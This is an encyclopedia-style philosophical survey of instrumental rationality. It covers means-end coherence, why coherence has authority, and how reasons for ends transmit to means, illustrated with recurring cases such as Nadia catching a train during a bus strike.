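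Schroeder makes this point about people who fail to do what they believe they ought to do. They can follow their conscience, or they can decide that they had no duty because they aren't going to do it anyway. He calls the second response rationalization and objects that the wide-scope view counts it as "precisely as good a way" of satisfying the requirement. Similarly, giving up an end because you aren't going to take the means is usually a sign of irresolution, and giving up the belief that the means are necessary for that reason is worse.

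Way accepts that these responses differ but denies that the wide-scope requirement has to explain the difference. Anyone who violates the requirement is irrational, but complying with it is not enough to be rational. A person must also form and revise their attitudes on an appropriate basis, which separate basing principles specify. Brunero and Broome give similar replies. We need such principles anyway, since someone who believes what the evidence supports is still irrational if they believe it only out of wishful thinking.

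Way sketches two possible tests, and Nadia fails both. The first is whether the step preserves correctness, as a valid argument preserves truth. Nadia could be right that she won't catch the train even if the train is the only way to get there, so if she drops her belief that it is the only way on that basis, she could be dropping a true belief. The second is whether the consideration she relies on would, if true, be a good reason for the change. The fact that she is still in bed at eight is not evidence that the buses are running.

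Schroeder replies that if some other principle forbids Nadia to drop her belief, she has fewer ways to comply, and the wide-scope requirement starts to collapse into the narrow-scope one. Way answers that a basing principle only forbids her to drop the belief *for a bad reason*. She is free to drop it if she hears on the radio that the strike is over. Likewise, the wide-scope requirement allows the ruler to give up his ambition, and the basing principles explain why horror at what it would take is a much better basis for doing so than laziness.

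Niko Kolodny's version of the objection is harder to answer. Under his proposed test, a requirement can forbid a conflict between attitudes only if a person in the conflict can reason their way out of it from either side. Reasoning starts from attitudes that a person has. Nadia can reason from her end and her belief to an intention to catch the train, but not from the mere lack of that intention to giving up her end. She could reason from a belief that she lacks the intention, but that belief is a further attitude. If his test is right, the wide-scope requirement fails it.

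Way thinks the test is too strict. If Nadia *knows* that the train is the only way to get there, this knowledge can be part of an incoherent combination, and the test would require that she be able to reason her way out of that belief. But a person can hold a belief rationally without being able to give it up rationally. Way concedes that if a person's end and belief are both rational, and they have no rational way to give up either, it is not implausible that they are required to intend the means. This would make the narrow-scope reading right about the conscientious traveller and wrong about the ruler, which is what most people would say about the cases before hearing either theory.

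### Pressure instead of rules

Both readings assume that incoherent people are irrational because they break a rule, much as running a red light is illegal because a law forbids it. Fogal denies this in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*. Suppose that on the day of the strike Nadia intends to be at the interview and believes that she must catch the train to get there. She also believes that catching it would have terrible consequences for her family, so she does not intend to catch it. Something is wrong with her attitudes as long as she still intends to be at the interview. But Fogal doubts that her mistake is failing to intend to catch the train. On his view, the mistake lies in all of these attitudes taken together, including her belief about her family.

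A similar problem arises if Nadia also intends to be at home all morning and believes this requires her not to catch the train. Whatever she intends about the train, she breaks the means-end rule for one of her ends. A defender of rules could add another rule against the whole conflicting set of intentions and beliefs, but then Nadia would be making several errors when she seems to have made only one. In Fogal's view, adding "other things being equal" to the original rule doesn't help much, because the real explanation would be whatever settles whether other things are equal.

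Fogal proposes instead that attitudes exert rational pressure on one another. This pressure has a direction and a strength. Nadia's end and her belief together create substantial pressure to intend to catch the train, and her belief about her family creates pressure against it. Other attitudes, such as a suspicion that the report of the strike was a hoax, can weaken a pressure without opposing it. Whether she is rational depends on how these pressures balance and whether she responds to the balance in the right way. Fogal suggests estimating a pressure's strength by asking how strong her reasons would be if the attitudes that create it were fully justified.

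This fits some of the cases better than a strict rule does. Someone who is only fairly sure that stealing a car is the only way to arrive on time is under less pressure to choose between theft and lateness than someone who is certain. Fogal also holds that the absence of an attitude exerts no pressure. If so, Nadia's lack of an intention to catch the train puts no pressure on her to give up the interview, and we need no separate principle to explain the asymmetry that troubled Schroeder and Kolodny.

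But the ruler is again a problem for this view. If he has no scruples, his ambition and his belief put him under strong pressure to intend the killing, and he is under no opposing pressure. Fogal can say that this is not a good reason to kill anyone, since he distinguishes the pressure that attitudes create from the support that reasons give, and he leaves open what authority the pressure has. He also says that his counterexamples are not decisive. In most of them the agent is still incoherent somewhere, so they count more against the claim that the formula explains irrationality than against using the formula to detect it.

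### Actions that take time

The formula describes a person's attitudes at an instant, but pursuing an end, such as catching a train, takes time. Sergio Tenenbaum's *Rational Powers in Action* (2020) bases its theory of instrumental rationality on what people are doing. As Brunero explains it, the theory applies to anyone who is intentionally pursuing an end, and the reasoning leads from that pursuit to the pursuit of means. These means can be necessary, sufficient or merely helpful. At a minimum, rationality requires someone pursuing an end to take at least one means that she knows would be enough to achieve it, and to abandon an end when she realises that she can't achieve all her ends together.

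Many of the actions Tenenbaum has in mind are "gappy". Someone baking a cake turns on the oven, checks on the cat, whips the eggs, listens to the radio and measures the flour. They are baking a cake throughout, although checking on the cat and listening to the radio contribute nothing to it. Nadia is likewise on her way to the interview while she reads a magazine on the platform. This view seems to need no special clause for the doctoral student, since she can be pursuing her degree for years before she does anything about the paperwork.

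Brunero raises two objections in a paper that appeared alongside Tenenbaum's replies in Philosophical Inquiries (2023). The first concerns people who haven't started pursuing their end. Suppose someone has decided to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that they must intend to register. Registration is about to close, and they still don't intend to. This is a standard case of incoherence, but the swimmer has not yet done anything toward swimming in the race. Tenenbaum's theory allows an action to begin with a gap, so that forming the intention already counts as the start. Brunero replies that if the swimmer never takes a step, there is no action for the gap to be part of. As a modest repair, he suggests letting the theory apply to intentions for the future as well as to actions under way.

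The other objection is about sufficient means. Patty, who chairs a philosophy department, is trying to get permission to hire a logician. The only means she knows to be sufficient is to blackmail the dean. She refuses to do that and lobbies the committee instead, though she isn't sure it will work. She isn't irrational to do so. Tenenbaum redescribes her end as *trying* to get a hire, and lobbying is sufficient for that.

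Brunero thinks this misdescribes Patty's end, which is to get a logician, not just to try. It also excuses too many people. Suppose a second Patty could get the post by walking over to the mathematics building and collecting a form. She has an irrational terror of the building, so she lobbies the committee instead. She is just as unwilling to use the sure means, and we could redescribe her end in the same way, but she does seem instrumentally irrational. The difference is that only the first Patty has a good reason for refusing. Whether an agent violates a norm for sufficient means must therefore depend on her reasons for rejecting a means, and not only on whether her pursuits fit together.

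## Why should an agent be coherent about means and ends?

On the day of the bus strike, Nadia is means-end incoherent at 7:45 if she still doesn't intend to catch the train. Philosophers disagree about why she should care. She may lose a good job because of it, but she would be just as incoherent if the job were a bad one, or if she were planning a murder.

### What an answer has to explain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality sets out two claims that an answer should explain. The Violation Claim is that anyone who is means-end incoherent violates some requirement. The Satisfaction Claim is that anyone who avoids or escapes incoherence, however they do it, satisfies a requirement that they would not have satisfied by staying incoherent. If Nadia gives up the interview out of laziness, she may be making a mistake, but she has also corrected her incoherence.

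A further question is whether the requirement has any authority over Nadia. In *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality*, Way describes this authority as something that morality and prudence have and etiquette and freemasonry lack. Many philosophers take such authority to mean that Nadia has a reason to comply, though Way thinks this requires further assumptions.

The reason would also have to apply on every occasion. A habit of checking the timetable can be worth having even though checking is no use on most mornings. Similarly, a reason to be generally disposed to coherence need not be a reason for Nadia to be coherent at 7:45 today.

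Joseph Raz doubts that it is always irrational to have an end without intending the means. In *Instrumental Rationality: A Reprise* (2005), he describes a smoker who has failed to cut down gradually and now believes he can give up only by stopping altogether. The smoker still intends to give up, but he has not yet formed the intention to stop, because he is nerving himself up to it. This is a good objection to a rough version of the norm, but the exact version applies to him only if he believes he has to form the intention now. Someone who is nerving himself up probably thinks he can form it later.

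### Is one of the attitudes always a mistake?

Niko Kolodny, Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord have each defended the view that incoherence is always a sign of some other fault, in that the agent either has an attitude she ought not to have or lacks one she ought to have. Suppose Nadia intends to go to a job interview and believes that, because of a strike, she needs the train to get there, but she does not intend to catch it. If the firm sells worthless savings plans, she ought not to intend to go to the interview. If she could easily have learned that the strike ended last night, she ought not to believe that she needs the train. If the job is a good one and the strike is still on, she ought to intend to catch the train.

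The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out an argument that this holds in every case. Suppose that it is not true that Nadia ought to give up her belief, and not true that she ought to give up her end:

1. Someone who is considering a question, and for whom it isn't true that she ought not to hold a certain belief about it, ought to hold that belief. So Nadia ought to believe that she will get to the interview only if she intends to catch the train.
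2. If it isn't true that someone ought not to intend an end, she ought to intend it. So Nadia ought to intend to be at the interview.
3. She ought to intend to be there only if she ought to be there. So she ought to be there.
4. If she ought to be there, and ought to believe that this depends on her intending to catch the train, she ought to intend to catch it.

The second step is the weak one, because some ends are permissible but not required. If a shopper needs a can of beans and two are equally good, it isn't true that she ought to intend to take the left one, or that she ought not to. Suppose Nadia has as much reason to spend the day at home as to go to the interview. Her reasons permit her to intend to go, and they also permit her not to intend to catch the train. Her belief about the train is well supported. If she holds that belief and intends to go, but doesn't intend to catch the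 train, she is incoherent even though none of these is a mistake on its own.

Kolodny and Lord have suggested that adopting an end can change an agent's reasons, so that once Nadia settles on the interview, she ought to intend a means that was optional before. If every end did this, the ruler could give himself a reason to kill his rival just by adopting an end that the killing would serve. Limiting the effect to permissible ends would avoid that result, but defenders of the view would then have to explain why intentions add reasons only when the end is permissible.

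Kiesewetter argues instead that someone who keeps an intention she won't carry out is liable to waste time and effort on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia develops a related argument that compares whole patterns of intentions. If Nadia doesn't intend to catch the train, she ought to believe that she doesn't. She also ought to believe that she will be at the interview only if she intends to catch the train. So she ought to believe that she won't be there, which makes it pointless to intend to be. Since there is always some reason against having an intention, it is better for her to have neither intention than to intend only the end. It may be best to have both, but intending only the end is never the pattern she ought to have.

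This argument covers permissible ends, but it assumes that people ought to know what they don't intend. Suppose Nadia decided on Monday night to catch the train, changed her mind while half asleep and has forgotten that she did. She may reasonably believe that she still intends to catch it, in which case the assumption is false of her and the argument doesn't apply.

This view has more trouble with the Satisfaction Claim. Suppose Nadia ought to believe that she needs the train, ought to intend to go to the interview, and ought to intend to catch the train. Instead, she drops the belief and gives up on the interview. She is now coherent and seems to have satisfied some requirement, but she has none of the attitudes she ought to have.

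One reply is that coherence is necessary for having the right attitudes, and that people ought to do whatever is necessary for what they ought to do. By similar reasoning, a man who ought to post a letter ought either to post it or to burn it, so he does something he ought to do if he burns it. Worse, if Nadia ought to intend to catch the train, the reply implies that she ought either to intend to catch it or to be incoherent. She could then satisfy a requirement by remaining incoherent.

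### Is the authority only apparent?

Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, denies that there are reasons to comply with rational requirements in general. He argues that such reasons would lead to bootstrapping, because he thinks not all rational requirements have wide scope. He adds that it is unclear what these reasons would be, and that people don't usually treat rational requirements as reasons. On his transparency account, the pressure people feel to be rational comes from their own beliefs about their reasons. So when Nadia's brother tells her she is being irrational, he is pointing out something she already thinks she has reason to do.

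An incoherent person may not yet have any belief about which attitude to change. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests how the account could answer this problem. If Nadia can know that she is incoherent, and that incoherence always involves a mistake, she can know that she ought to change something. She therefore ought to work out what to change, and once she has formed a judgement, rationality requires her to follow it. This would explain why she satisfies a requirement even if she wrongly concludes that she should stay at home.

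It doesn't explain what happens when someone escapes incoherence against her own judgement. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes she can do it only by poisoning the office coffee. She knows she ought to give up the murder, but instead she forms the intention to poison the coffee. She has gone against her reasons and her own view of them, yet she still seems to have satisfied some requirement.

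Bridges (2009), in *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency*, argues that Kolodny fails to explain why rationality appears to have authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality gives one reason for doubt: rationality seems to matter from other people's point of view too. Nadia's brother may think the interview is a waste of a day and have no idea what she thinks she has reason to do. He can still criticise her for intending to go but not intending to catch the only train, and her beliefs about her reasons don't explain why that criticism seems right to him.

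### A reason for coherence itself

Perhaps Nadia ought to be coherent just as she ought not to torture anyone. This would explain both claims, since an incoherent agent would be doing what she ought not to do, and she could comply by becoming coherent in any way. A mere reason to be coherent would not be enough, because other reasons could outweigh it, and an incoherent agent might then violate no requirement.

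Defenders of this view still have to explain why an agent ought to be coherent. One difficulty is that coherence involves both beliefs and intentions. Reasons for intentions usually concern what is worth doing, while reasons for beliefs concern what is true. If someone pays Nadia to believe that the buses are running, the payment is no evidence that they are, and neither is the fact that believing it would make her more coherent.

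Jonathan Way suggests that incoherence wastes effort. Someone who intends an end monitors progress towards it and is ready to take means to it, which uses up psychological resources. If Nadia won't get to the interview, she gains nothing by watching the clock. This gives her a reason to intend the means or drop the end, but seemingly no reason to drop her belief that the train is necessary. If the belief is true, dropping it won't get her to the interview, and her effort will still be wasted. If the belief is false, her effort may not be wasted, since she might catch a bus instead.

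Bratman appeals again to our reason to govern ourselves, which he takes to be intrinsic. On his account, coherence is part of self-governance and not just something that tends to promote it, so every time Nadia is incoherent, she fails to govern herself in that respect. His account therefore applies to each particular occasion, whereas an appeal to good habits would not. He makes an exception for people who can't revise their ends, but this doesn't settle whether everyone else always has a reason to govern themselves. It may be good that a poisoner can govern himself in general, but it is hard to see what is good about his doing so while he looks for poison. Even if there is always such a reason, Bratman would need to explain why other reasons can't outweigh it.

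Some philosophers think the reason to be coherent need not be derived from anything else. They appeal to H. A. Prichard, who denied that anything outside morality could justify being moral, and they say the same of coherence. Critics reply that pursuing coherence for its own sake is fetishistic, and that coherence's authority is less self-evident than Prichard took morality's to be.

Alex Worsnip also holds that coherence gives us reasons of its own, but he thinks they are reasons to deliberate in a certain way. When Nadia considers what to do, she can compare going by train with staying at home, but she should not count as a third option the incoherent combination of intending to go, believing that she needs to intend to catch the train, and not intending to catch it. Worsnip thinks it is simply fitting to deliberate like this. The proposal avoids treating coherence as evidence about buses,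 and it allows any way of resolving the incoherence. It is less clear how it applies when nobody is deliberating. If Nadia is just looking out of the window at 7:45, she is incoherent, but she isn't treating the combination as an option.

### Good functioning

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, imagines a woman who has resolved to buy a car. She knows that she can't buy it without making an offer, but says she never intends to make one. Something has gone wrong, whether or not the car is worth buying. Raz locates the fault in her capacity to respond to what she takes to be reasons, and calls it "an executive defect in the agent". He denies that her resolution gives her a reason to make an offer.

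An agent's failure to take the means to his end can make the outcome better. A poisoner who never gets round to buying the poison has still failed as a rational agent, even though his victim lives. In Raz's view, the good result was luck, and the poisoner deserves no credit for it.

In his reply to critics, Raz argues that incoherence can be a defect even if we don't always have a reason to repair it, because a capacity can be valuable without every use of it being valuable. Sight is worth having, but there is nothing good about some of the things we see. Rationality is valuable because it is part of being a person, but there is no value at all in a murderer's being rational about his means. When there is a reason to take the means, it comes from the end. In Raz's example, John needs milk for his baby and knows that he has to go to the shop to get it. His reason to go is that he will get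 the milk. It would be odd for him to go in order to avoid being irrational.

Raz also denies that there are any standards specific to means and ends. He considers two lecturers. One cares about teaching well and believes this requires detailed comments on students' essays, but is too self-indulgent to write them. The other believes he ought to care about teaching, but is too self-indulgent to do so. Only the first fails to take the means to his end, but Raz thinks both fail by the same standard. Dithering can likewise keep people from adopting ends or from pursuing them. Raz distinguishes these failures from clumsiness, which makes people bad at achieving their ends but is not a failure to respond to reasons.

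This explains how the woman with the car can be irrational even if she has no reason to change anything. But when we call someone incoherent, we usually mean that she should change something, and people who notice their own incoherence feel pressure to change. A bad result in a sight test is not a criticism of the patient or a demand to see better. Raz's view also fits the Satisfaction Claim poorly. If Nadia escapes incoherence by wishful thinking about the buses, her rational capacities are not working well, even though her attitudes no longer clash.

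### Attitudes that can't all succeed

John Brunero explains the clash by what it would take for each attitude to succeed. A belief succeeds if it is true, and an intention succeeds if the agent carries it out. Nadia intends to be at the interview and believes she will get there only if she intends now to catch the train, but she doesn't intend to catch it. If her belief is true, she won't get there, and her intention to be there will fail. Her belief and her intention therefore can't both succeed unless she also intends to catch the train.

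This is true in every case of means-end incoherence, whether the end is obligatory, optional or wicked. Every way of resolving the incoherence also removes the problem. If Nadia intends to catch the train, gives up the interview or drops the belief, it is no longer certain that one of her attitudes will fail.

It doesn't follow that the guarantee of failure is what makes her irrational. The preface paradox involves a similar guarantee. An author believes every claim in her book but also believes that the book contains at least one error. Her beliefs can't all be true, but many people think she is rational to hold them. Raz makes a similar point about contradictions. When we find one, we learn that at least one of our beliefs is false, which we already knew, and often we don't learn which. Brunero therefore needs to explain why guaranteed failure is worse in Nadia's case. One difference is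 that Nadia's intention is supposed to guide what she does this morning, and it can't do that successfully if she is right about the train. But this doesn't show that she has a reason to make it successful, since it would be better for some intentions, such as the poisoner's, to fail.

### Can norms on belief do the work?

Cognitivists about instrumental rationality try to derive the norm from norms on belief. Their strongest premise is that anyone who intends to do something believes that they will do it. Gilbert Harman and Kieran Setiya have both developed versions of this view. If it is right, Nadia has the first two of the following beliefs, and they commit her to the third:

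1. I will be at the interview. (She believes this because she intends to be there.)
2. If I will be at the interview, I intend to catch the 8:15. (This is her belief about the means.)
3. I intend to catch the 8:15. (This follows from 1 and 2.)

A norm called closure requires people who believe *p*, and believe that if *p* then *q*, to believe *q*. So Nadia must either come to believe 3 or give up 1 or 2. Giving up either one makes her coherent, because without 1 she no longer intends to be at the interview, and without 2 she no longer believes that she needs to intend to catch the train.

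Adopting 3 doesn't guarantee coherence, because she can believe that she intends to catch the train and be wrong. If she has forgotten that she changed her mind on Monday night, she believes all three statements and complies with closure, but she is still means-end incoherent because she doesn't intend to catch the train.

A cognitivist could claim that believing you have an intention is enough to give you one, but people can be mistaken about their other attitudes, and there is no obvious reason intentions should be different. Setiya argues instead that it is irrational to have a false belief about your own intentions. False beliefs are not usually incoherent, so this exception needs an explanation.

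The premise that intending to do something involves believing that you will do it is also doubtful. Bratman describes a cyclist who intends to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doesn't believe that he will, because he knows he tends to ride on autopilot. Suppose he also believes that he will stop only if he intends now to take a different road, and he doesn't intend to take it. He is then as incoherent as Nadia, but his incoherence can't be derived from a belief that he will stop, because he has no such belief.

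Jay Wallace uses a weaker premise, which is that people who intend to do something believe that it is *possible* for them to do it. His version starts from what Nadia doesn't intend:

1. I do not intend to catch the 8:15.
2. If I do not intend to catch the 8:15, it is not possible for me to be at the interview.
3. It is not possible for me to be at the interview. (This follows from 1 and 2.)
4. It is possible for me to be at the interview. (She believes this because she intends to be there.)

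The third and fourth beliefs contradict each other. But Nadia has the first belief only if she has noticed that she lacks the intention. If she hasn't noticed, or wrongly thinks that she intends to catch the train, the contradiction doesn't arise. Wallace can reply that rationality requires her to notice in a situation like this, even if it doesn't require people to keep track of everything they don't intend. That is plausible, but it adds a special requirement of self-knowledge to the ordinary norms on belief.

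The weakest premise that cognitivists have used is that people who intend to do something don't believe that they *won't* do it. In this version, Nadia believes that she doesn't intend to catch the train, and that unless she intends to, she won't be at the interview. Closure then puts pressure on her to conclude that she won't be there, and if she does, she can no longer intend to be. She could avoid the conclusion by giving up her belief that she lacks the intention, but she has very good evidence for that belief. If she follows her evidence about herself and the train, she has to give up her intention to be at the interview. This account leaves out the most natural way to become coherent, which is to decide to catch the train.

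Raz has a more general objection to locating the fault in Nadia's beliefs. Suppose Wallace is right, and she falsely believes that it is possible for her to be at the interview. People who try to do something impossible usually waste a lot of effort on it. Nadia avoids this by not taking the necessary steps, which is what was supposed to be wrong with her. Raz says that the problem with such an agent now looks like "his saving grace". The false belief may accompany Nadia's practical failure, but it doesn't seem to explain why it is a failure.

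### Willing an end as committing oneself to the means

Immanuel Kant distinguished two kinds of imperative in the *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A hypothetical imperative commands an action as a means to something the agent wills, as in "if you intend to go to law school, take the entrance exam." The command does not apply if the agent has no end that the exam would serve. A categorical imperative, such as a command to help someone drowning nearby, applies whatever the agent's ends are. Kant thought hypothetical imperatives needed little explanation, because anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means in their power, so far as reason has decisive influence on what they do. He called this proposition analytic, or true in virtue of the concepts involved.

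It seems better to read Kant as claiming that reason *requires* someone who wills the end to will the means. Without the qualification about reason, his proposition would make incoherence impossible, since anyone who didn't will the means would not will the end. But Kant thought that imperatives apply to a will that can fail to follow them. He also thought that the same kind of imperative applies to a doctor who intends to cure a patient and a poisoner who intends to kill one.

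Worsnip's account of incoherence suggests a position in between. He thinks that having an intention partly involves being disposed to revise one's attitudes when one becomes fully aware that they are incoherent. If Nadia clearly saw that she intended to be at the interview, that she needed to intend to catch the train, and that she didn't, but had no tendency to change anything, she would arguably not count as intending to be there. She can still be incoherent while she is distracted or torn.

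Christine Korsgaard explains the authority of hypothetical imperatives by what willing an end involves. "Willing an end just is committing yourself to realizing the end," she writes, and this includes a commitment to the means. An agent can fail to honour that commitment, so incoherence remains possible. Nadia needs no further reason to intend to catch the train, because she committed herself to the necessary means when she decided to go to the interview. This account applies even to a single lapse, and it explains why she can also become coherent by giving up the interview, which ends the commitment.

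However, Korsgaard also holds that to will an end, an agent must see it as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. Wallace objects that people can have ends in which they see nothing good. Someone might intend to send an abusive message while seeing nothing good in sending it. If he believes he will send it only if he intends to look up the address, and he doesn't intend to look it up, he is incoherent, but on Korsgaard's account he has not prescribed the end to himself.

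Korsgaard also argues that someone who never conformed to the norm would not be an agent. If timidity, idleness or depression always diverted her from her ends, her will would be no different from whichever desire was strongest at the time, so she would not really will anything. But this argument depends on her always being diverted. Nadia can be incoherent this morning and remain an agent, as she has after every earlier lapse. The threat to her agency gives her a reason to conform only when there are enough other lapses to put it at risk.

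### Every lapse, or only the disposition?

Brunero's account covers every case of means-end incoherence and every way of resolving it, since it depends only on what the attitudes are. But it identifies a conflict without giving Nadia a reason to resolve it. Korsgaard's appeal to commitment gives her something to live up to on each occasion, but only for ends she endorses. Bratman's account would cover each lapse by an agent who can revise her ends, if there is always a reason for self-governance. Worsnip's account covers every incoherent combination of attitudes an agent might consider in deliberation.

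The view that one attitude is always at fault when an agent is incoherent could at best explain what is wrong with every violation. It doesn't explain why every way of escaping the incoherence satisfies a requirement. Kolodny's transparency account is meant to fill that gap, but it fails when people become coherent against their own judgement. Cognitivism covers only agents who have the right beliefs about what they intend, unless it is combined with a requirement of self-knowledge.

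Raz can classify any genuine malfunction as irrational, but the value he appeals to belongs to the capacity, not to each exercise of it. Korsgaard's argument about the survival of agency also supports at most a general disposition to be coherent. Kolodny doubts that even this disposition leads people to do what they have reason to do more often in the long run, because they can become coherent by dropping a good end as easily as by adopting a good means. Raz makes the more modest claim that people prone to this kind of irrationality are less likely to achieve their ends, whatever those are. If so, coherence makes Nadia more likely to get to the interview and the poisoner more likely to get his poison.

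## When does a reason for an end support a means?

Nadia can be coherent without a good reason to catch the 8:15. But if the job is good, she has a reason to go to the interview, and that looks like a reason to catch the train as well. Philosophers say the reason transmits from the end to the means.

A reason for an end can support a means even if the agent doesn't want the end. Raz imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and has a two-year-old to feed. She has a reason to feed the child, so it would make no sense to say that she has no reason to buy food. Writers on transmission therefore use "end" for something a person has reason to do, whether or not she is trying to do it.

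### Which reasons pass to which means?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out six simple principles, where E is the end and M is an action that serves it:

| | M is a necessary means to E | M is a sufficient means to E |
|---|---|---|
| If you ought to do E, you ought to do M. | Ought Necessity | Ought Sufficiency |
| A reason to do E is an equally strong reason to do M. | Strong Reasons Necessity | Strong Reasons Sufficiency |
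| A reason to do E is some reason to do M. | Weak Reasons Necessity | Weak Reasons Sufficiency |

Ought Sufficiency is the easiest to refute. Suppose Nadia ought to go to the interview. A taxi would get her there, but it is too expensive when the train will do, so it isn't true that she ought to take the taxi. At most she has a reason to take it, which the cost outweighs.

Raz's own proposal, the facilitative principle, concerns reasons rather than what one ought to do. If someone has an undefeated reason to do something, she has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the plans open to her that would facilitate it. A reason is undefeated if no competing reason beats it. Raz imagines someone who can see only one of three good films today. Her reasons to see A and B are equally strong, and her reasons to see C are weaker. She has reason to buy a ticket for A and reason to buy one for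 B, but no reason to buy one for C. Once she has bought a ticket for A, the case for A is stronger, and she no longer has reason to buy one for B.

A plan must also have a reasonable chance of working. If your grandmother lives on Easter Island and a strike has grounded the planes, you still have a reason to visit her today, but no reason to buy a plane ticket. The principle supports whole plans, and it supports a step within a plan only if the agent has adopted the plan and is pursuing it. Nadia therefore has a reason to go by train and a reason to go by bus, but has a reason to buy a train ticket only if she is going by train.

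### Means that nobody should take

John Broome objects that principles for sufficient means imply reasons that don't exist. Suppose you have a reason to avoid feeling hungry this afternoon. You could avoid it by eating the lunch on the table or by killing yourself. Weak Reasons Sufficiency implies that you have some reason to kill yourself, and Strong Reasons Sufficiency implies that this reason is as strong as your reason to avoid hunger. Broome thinks you plainly have no such reason.

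A similar case raises a problem for principles about necessary means. There is a reason to improve a college's policy, but any change needs a unanimous vote, and one old don opposes every change. The only way to get the reform is to kill him. Both Strong and Weak Reasons Necessity imply that there is a reason to kill him. Ought Necessity doesn't imply this, because if the reform requires a murder, it isn't true that anyone ought to bring it about. Raz's restriction to undefeated reasons seems to protect his principle from this case in the same way, but not from the hunger case, since nothing defeats your reason to avoid hunger.

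Mark Schroeder replies that these reasons exist but are odd to mention. When we tell people that there is a reason to do something, we usually suggest that the reason is weighty enough to matter. So it is misleading to say that avoiding hunger gives you a reason to kill yourself, and we mistake the misleading claim for a false one. Raz adds that the reasons against an action can't show that there is no reason for it. He imagines that your only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening, and that the flower will last two more days at most. It is then less clear that avoiding hunger gives you no reason to die. This suggests that our confidence about the original case comes partly from how much there is to live for.

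In *How Do Reasons Transmit to Non-Necessary Means?*, Kiesewetter and Gertken argue that Schroeder's explanation fails. The reasons to save a thousand valuable paintings massively outweigh the reasons to save one other, but it doesn't sound odd to say that there is a reason to save that one too. They also suggest announcing in advance that "reason" will include reasons too weak to affect any decision, and then considering a president with a mild headache, who could end it by taking a pill or by launching a nuclear missile that would kill him and hundreds of thousands of others. Even after the announcement, they find it highly counterintuitive that the headache gives him a reason to launch the missile. The paintings are the better argument, because Schroeder could reply that an announcement doesn't undo a habit of speech, but he would still need to explain why a single painting and a missile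 launch sound so different.

Kiesewetter and Gertken propose that a reason for an end transmits to the necessary means and to the necessary parts of an optimal means. Otherwise, a reason for an end is only a reason to *take means to it*, and need not be a reason for each of those means. The president has a reason to do something about his headache, but this gives him no reason to launch the missile.

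Kiesewetter and Gertken have to explain why poor means can still be better than none. Suppose you could reach someone stranded on an island quickly by boat, or by an exhausting swim of several hours. There seems to be more reason to swim than to do nothing, which suggests that there is some reason to swim. They answer that "more reason" can simply mean that one option is preferable given all the reasons. There is more reason to touch your nose than to kill someone, even if nothing counts in favour of touching your nose. Similarly, the reason to take some means to the rescue counts against doing nothing, which is enough to make swimming preferable. This answer is workable for the cases of hunger and the headache, but it doesn't help with the case of the old don, because his death is a necessary means.

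### Means that probably won't work

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate in 1986. He ought to review a certain book, and to do that he has to accept the invitation. But if he accepts, he almost certainly won't write the review. Professor Dispatch is in the same position, except that he very probably would write it if he accepted. Dispatch seems to have much more reason to accept, and it may not be true that Procrastinate ought to accept. If so, Ought Necessity and Strong Reasons Necessity are both false. The sufficiency principles are unaffected, since accepting is not enough to get a review written.

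Weak Reasons Necessity can still be true, because Procrastinate may have a slight reason to accept. But it also fails if Raz is right about a more extreme case, in which someone could do a thing but is certain not to. He holds that there is then no reason to take steps towards it.

Benjamin Kiesewetter defends Ought Necessity by arguing that, without it, Procrastinate could be in a position where he ought to accept and write the review, and also ought to decline. He can't do both, and Kiesewetter thinks that whenever someone ought to do each of two things, it must be possible to do both. He concludes that Procrastinate ought to accept. An advantage of this view is that it doesn't let Procrastinate's bad habits excuse him, but an editor who knew about those habits would still hope he declined, because he might accept and never write the review.

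If reasons come in degrees, a theory can say how much of a reason gets through to a means. Bedke (2017), in *Ends to Means*, proposes that an action is a means to an end if it makes the end more probable than the worst available action would. The weight it receives is proportional to the difference:

weight of M = weight of E × [Pr(E given M) − Pr(E given the worst option)]

Suppose that the interview has a weight of 10, and that Nadia's chance of arriving on time is 0.9 by train, 0.6 by bus and 0 if she stays at home. The train then gets a weight of 9 and the bus gets 6. If the review also has a weight of 10, and accepting gives Procrastinate a 0.05 chance of writing it and Dispatch a 0.95 chance, Procrastinate's reason to accept has a weight of 0.5 and Dispatch's has a weight of 9.5. (Neither will write it if he declines.)

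Bedke chooses the worst option as the baseline after rejecting other baselines. A writer might have a 0.75 probability of finishing a paper at home, 0.5 in the park and 0.25 at the cinema. If we compare each option with the average of the others, going to the park is not a means to finishing, since the average of 0.75 and 0.25 is also 0.5. But if the probability at home fell to 0.74, going to the park would become a means, although nothing about the park had changed. Comparing every option with zero avoids this problem, but it makes going to the cinema a means to finishing the paper even though no other option gives the writer a lower chance of doing so.

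Bedke is torn about his preferred baseline because it makes an action's status depend on what else is available. If Nadia can't stay at home and has only the train and the bus, the bus gets a weight of 0 and is no longer a means, while the train gets 3. The difference between them is still 3, as it was when she could stay at home, because changing the baseline takes the same amount off both. The baseline therefore affects which actions we call means, but not which of them the end supports more.

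A reason for an end supports an action only if the action helps make the end more probable. It is not enough that the end is likely to follow the action. Niko Kolodny's example is a boxer who gives himself away with the same small movement before every punch. A punch is more likely to land when he has made the movement, but the movement doesn't help it to land.

Kolodny's own principle ties the strength of the reason to the probability that the means will help bring about the end. Bedke objects with a case in which a nuclear warhead is heading for a city and the defenders have already fired an interceptor with a 0.5 chance of stopping it. They can raise the overall chance to 0.75 by firing a second interceptor, or to 0.7 by sending an electromagnetic pulse. The second interceptor has only a 0.25 chance of stopping the warhead, because it can do so only if the first one misses. The pulse acts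 before either interceptor and has a 0.4 chance. On a strict reading, Kolodny's principle favours the pulse, but the defenders have more reason to fire the second interceptor, since it would make the city safer than the pulse would. Bedke allows that a broader reading of "help" might remove the disagreement.

Bedke's formula does not settle the argument about Procrastinate, because the result depends on how his options are listed. If the options are to accept or to decline, Procrastinate has little reason to accept. If they include accepting *and writing the review*, that option makes the review certain and has the most support. Bedke leaves open whether either list is the right one, so Kiesewetter can say that the longer list is right, because Procrastinate can write the review.

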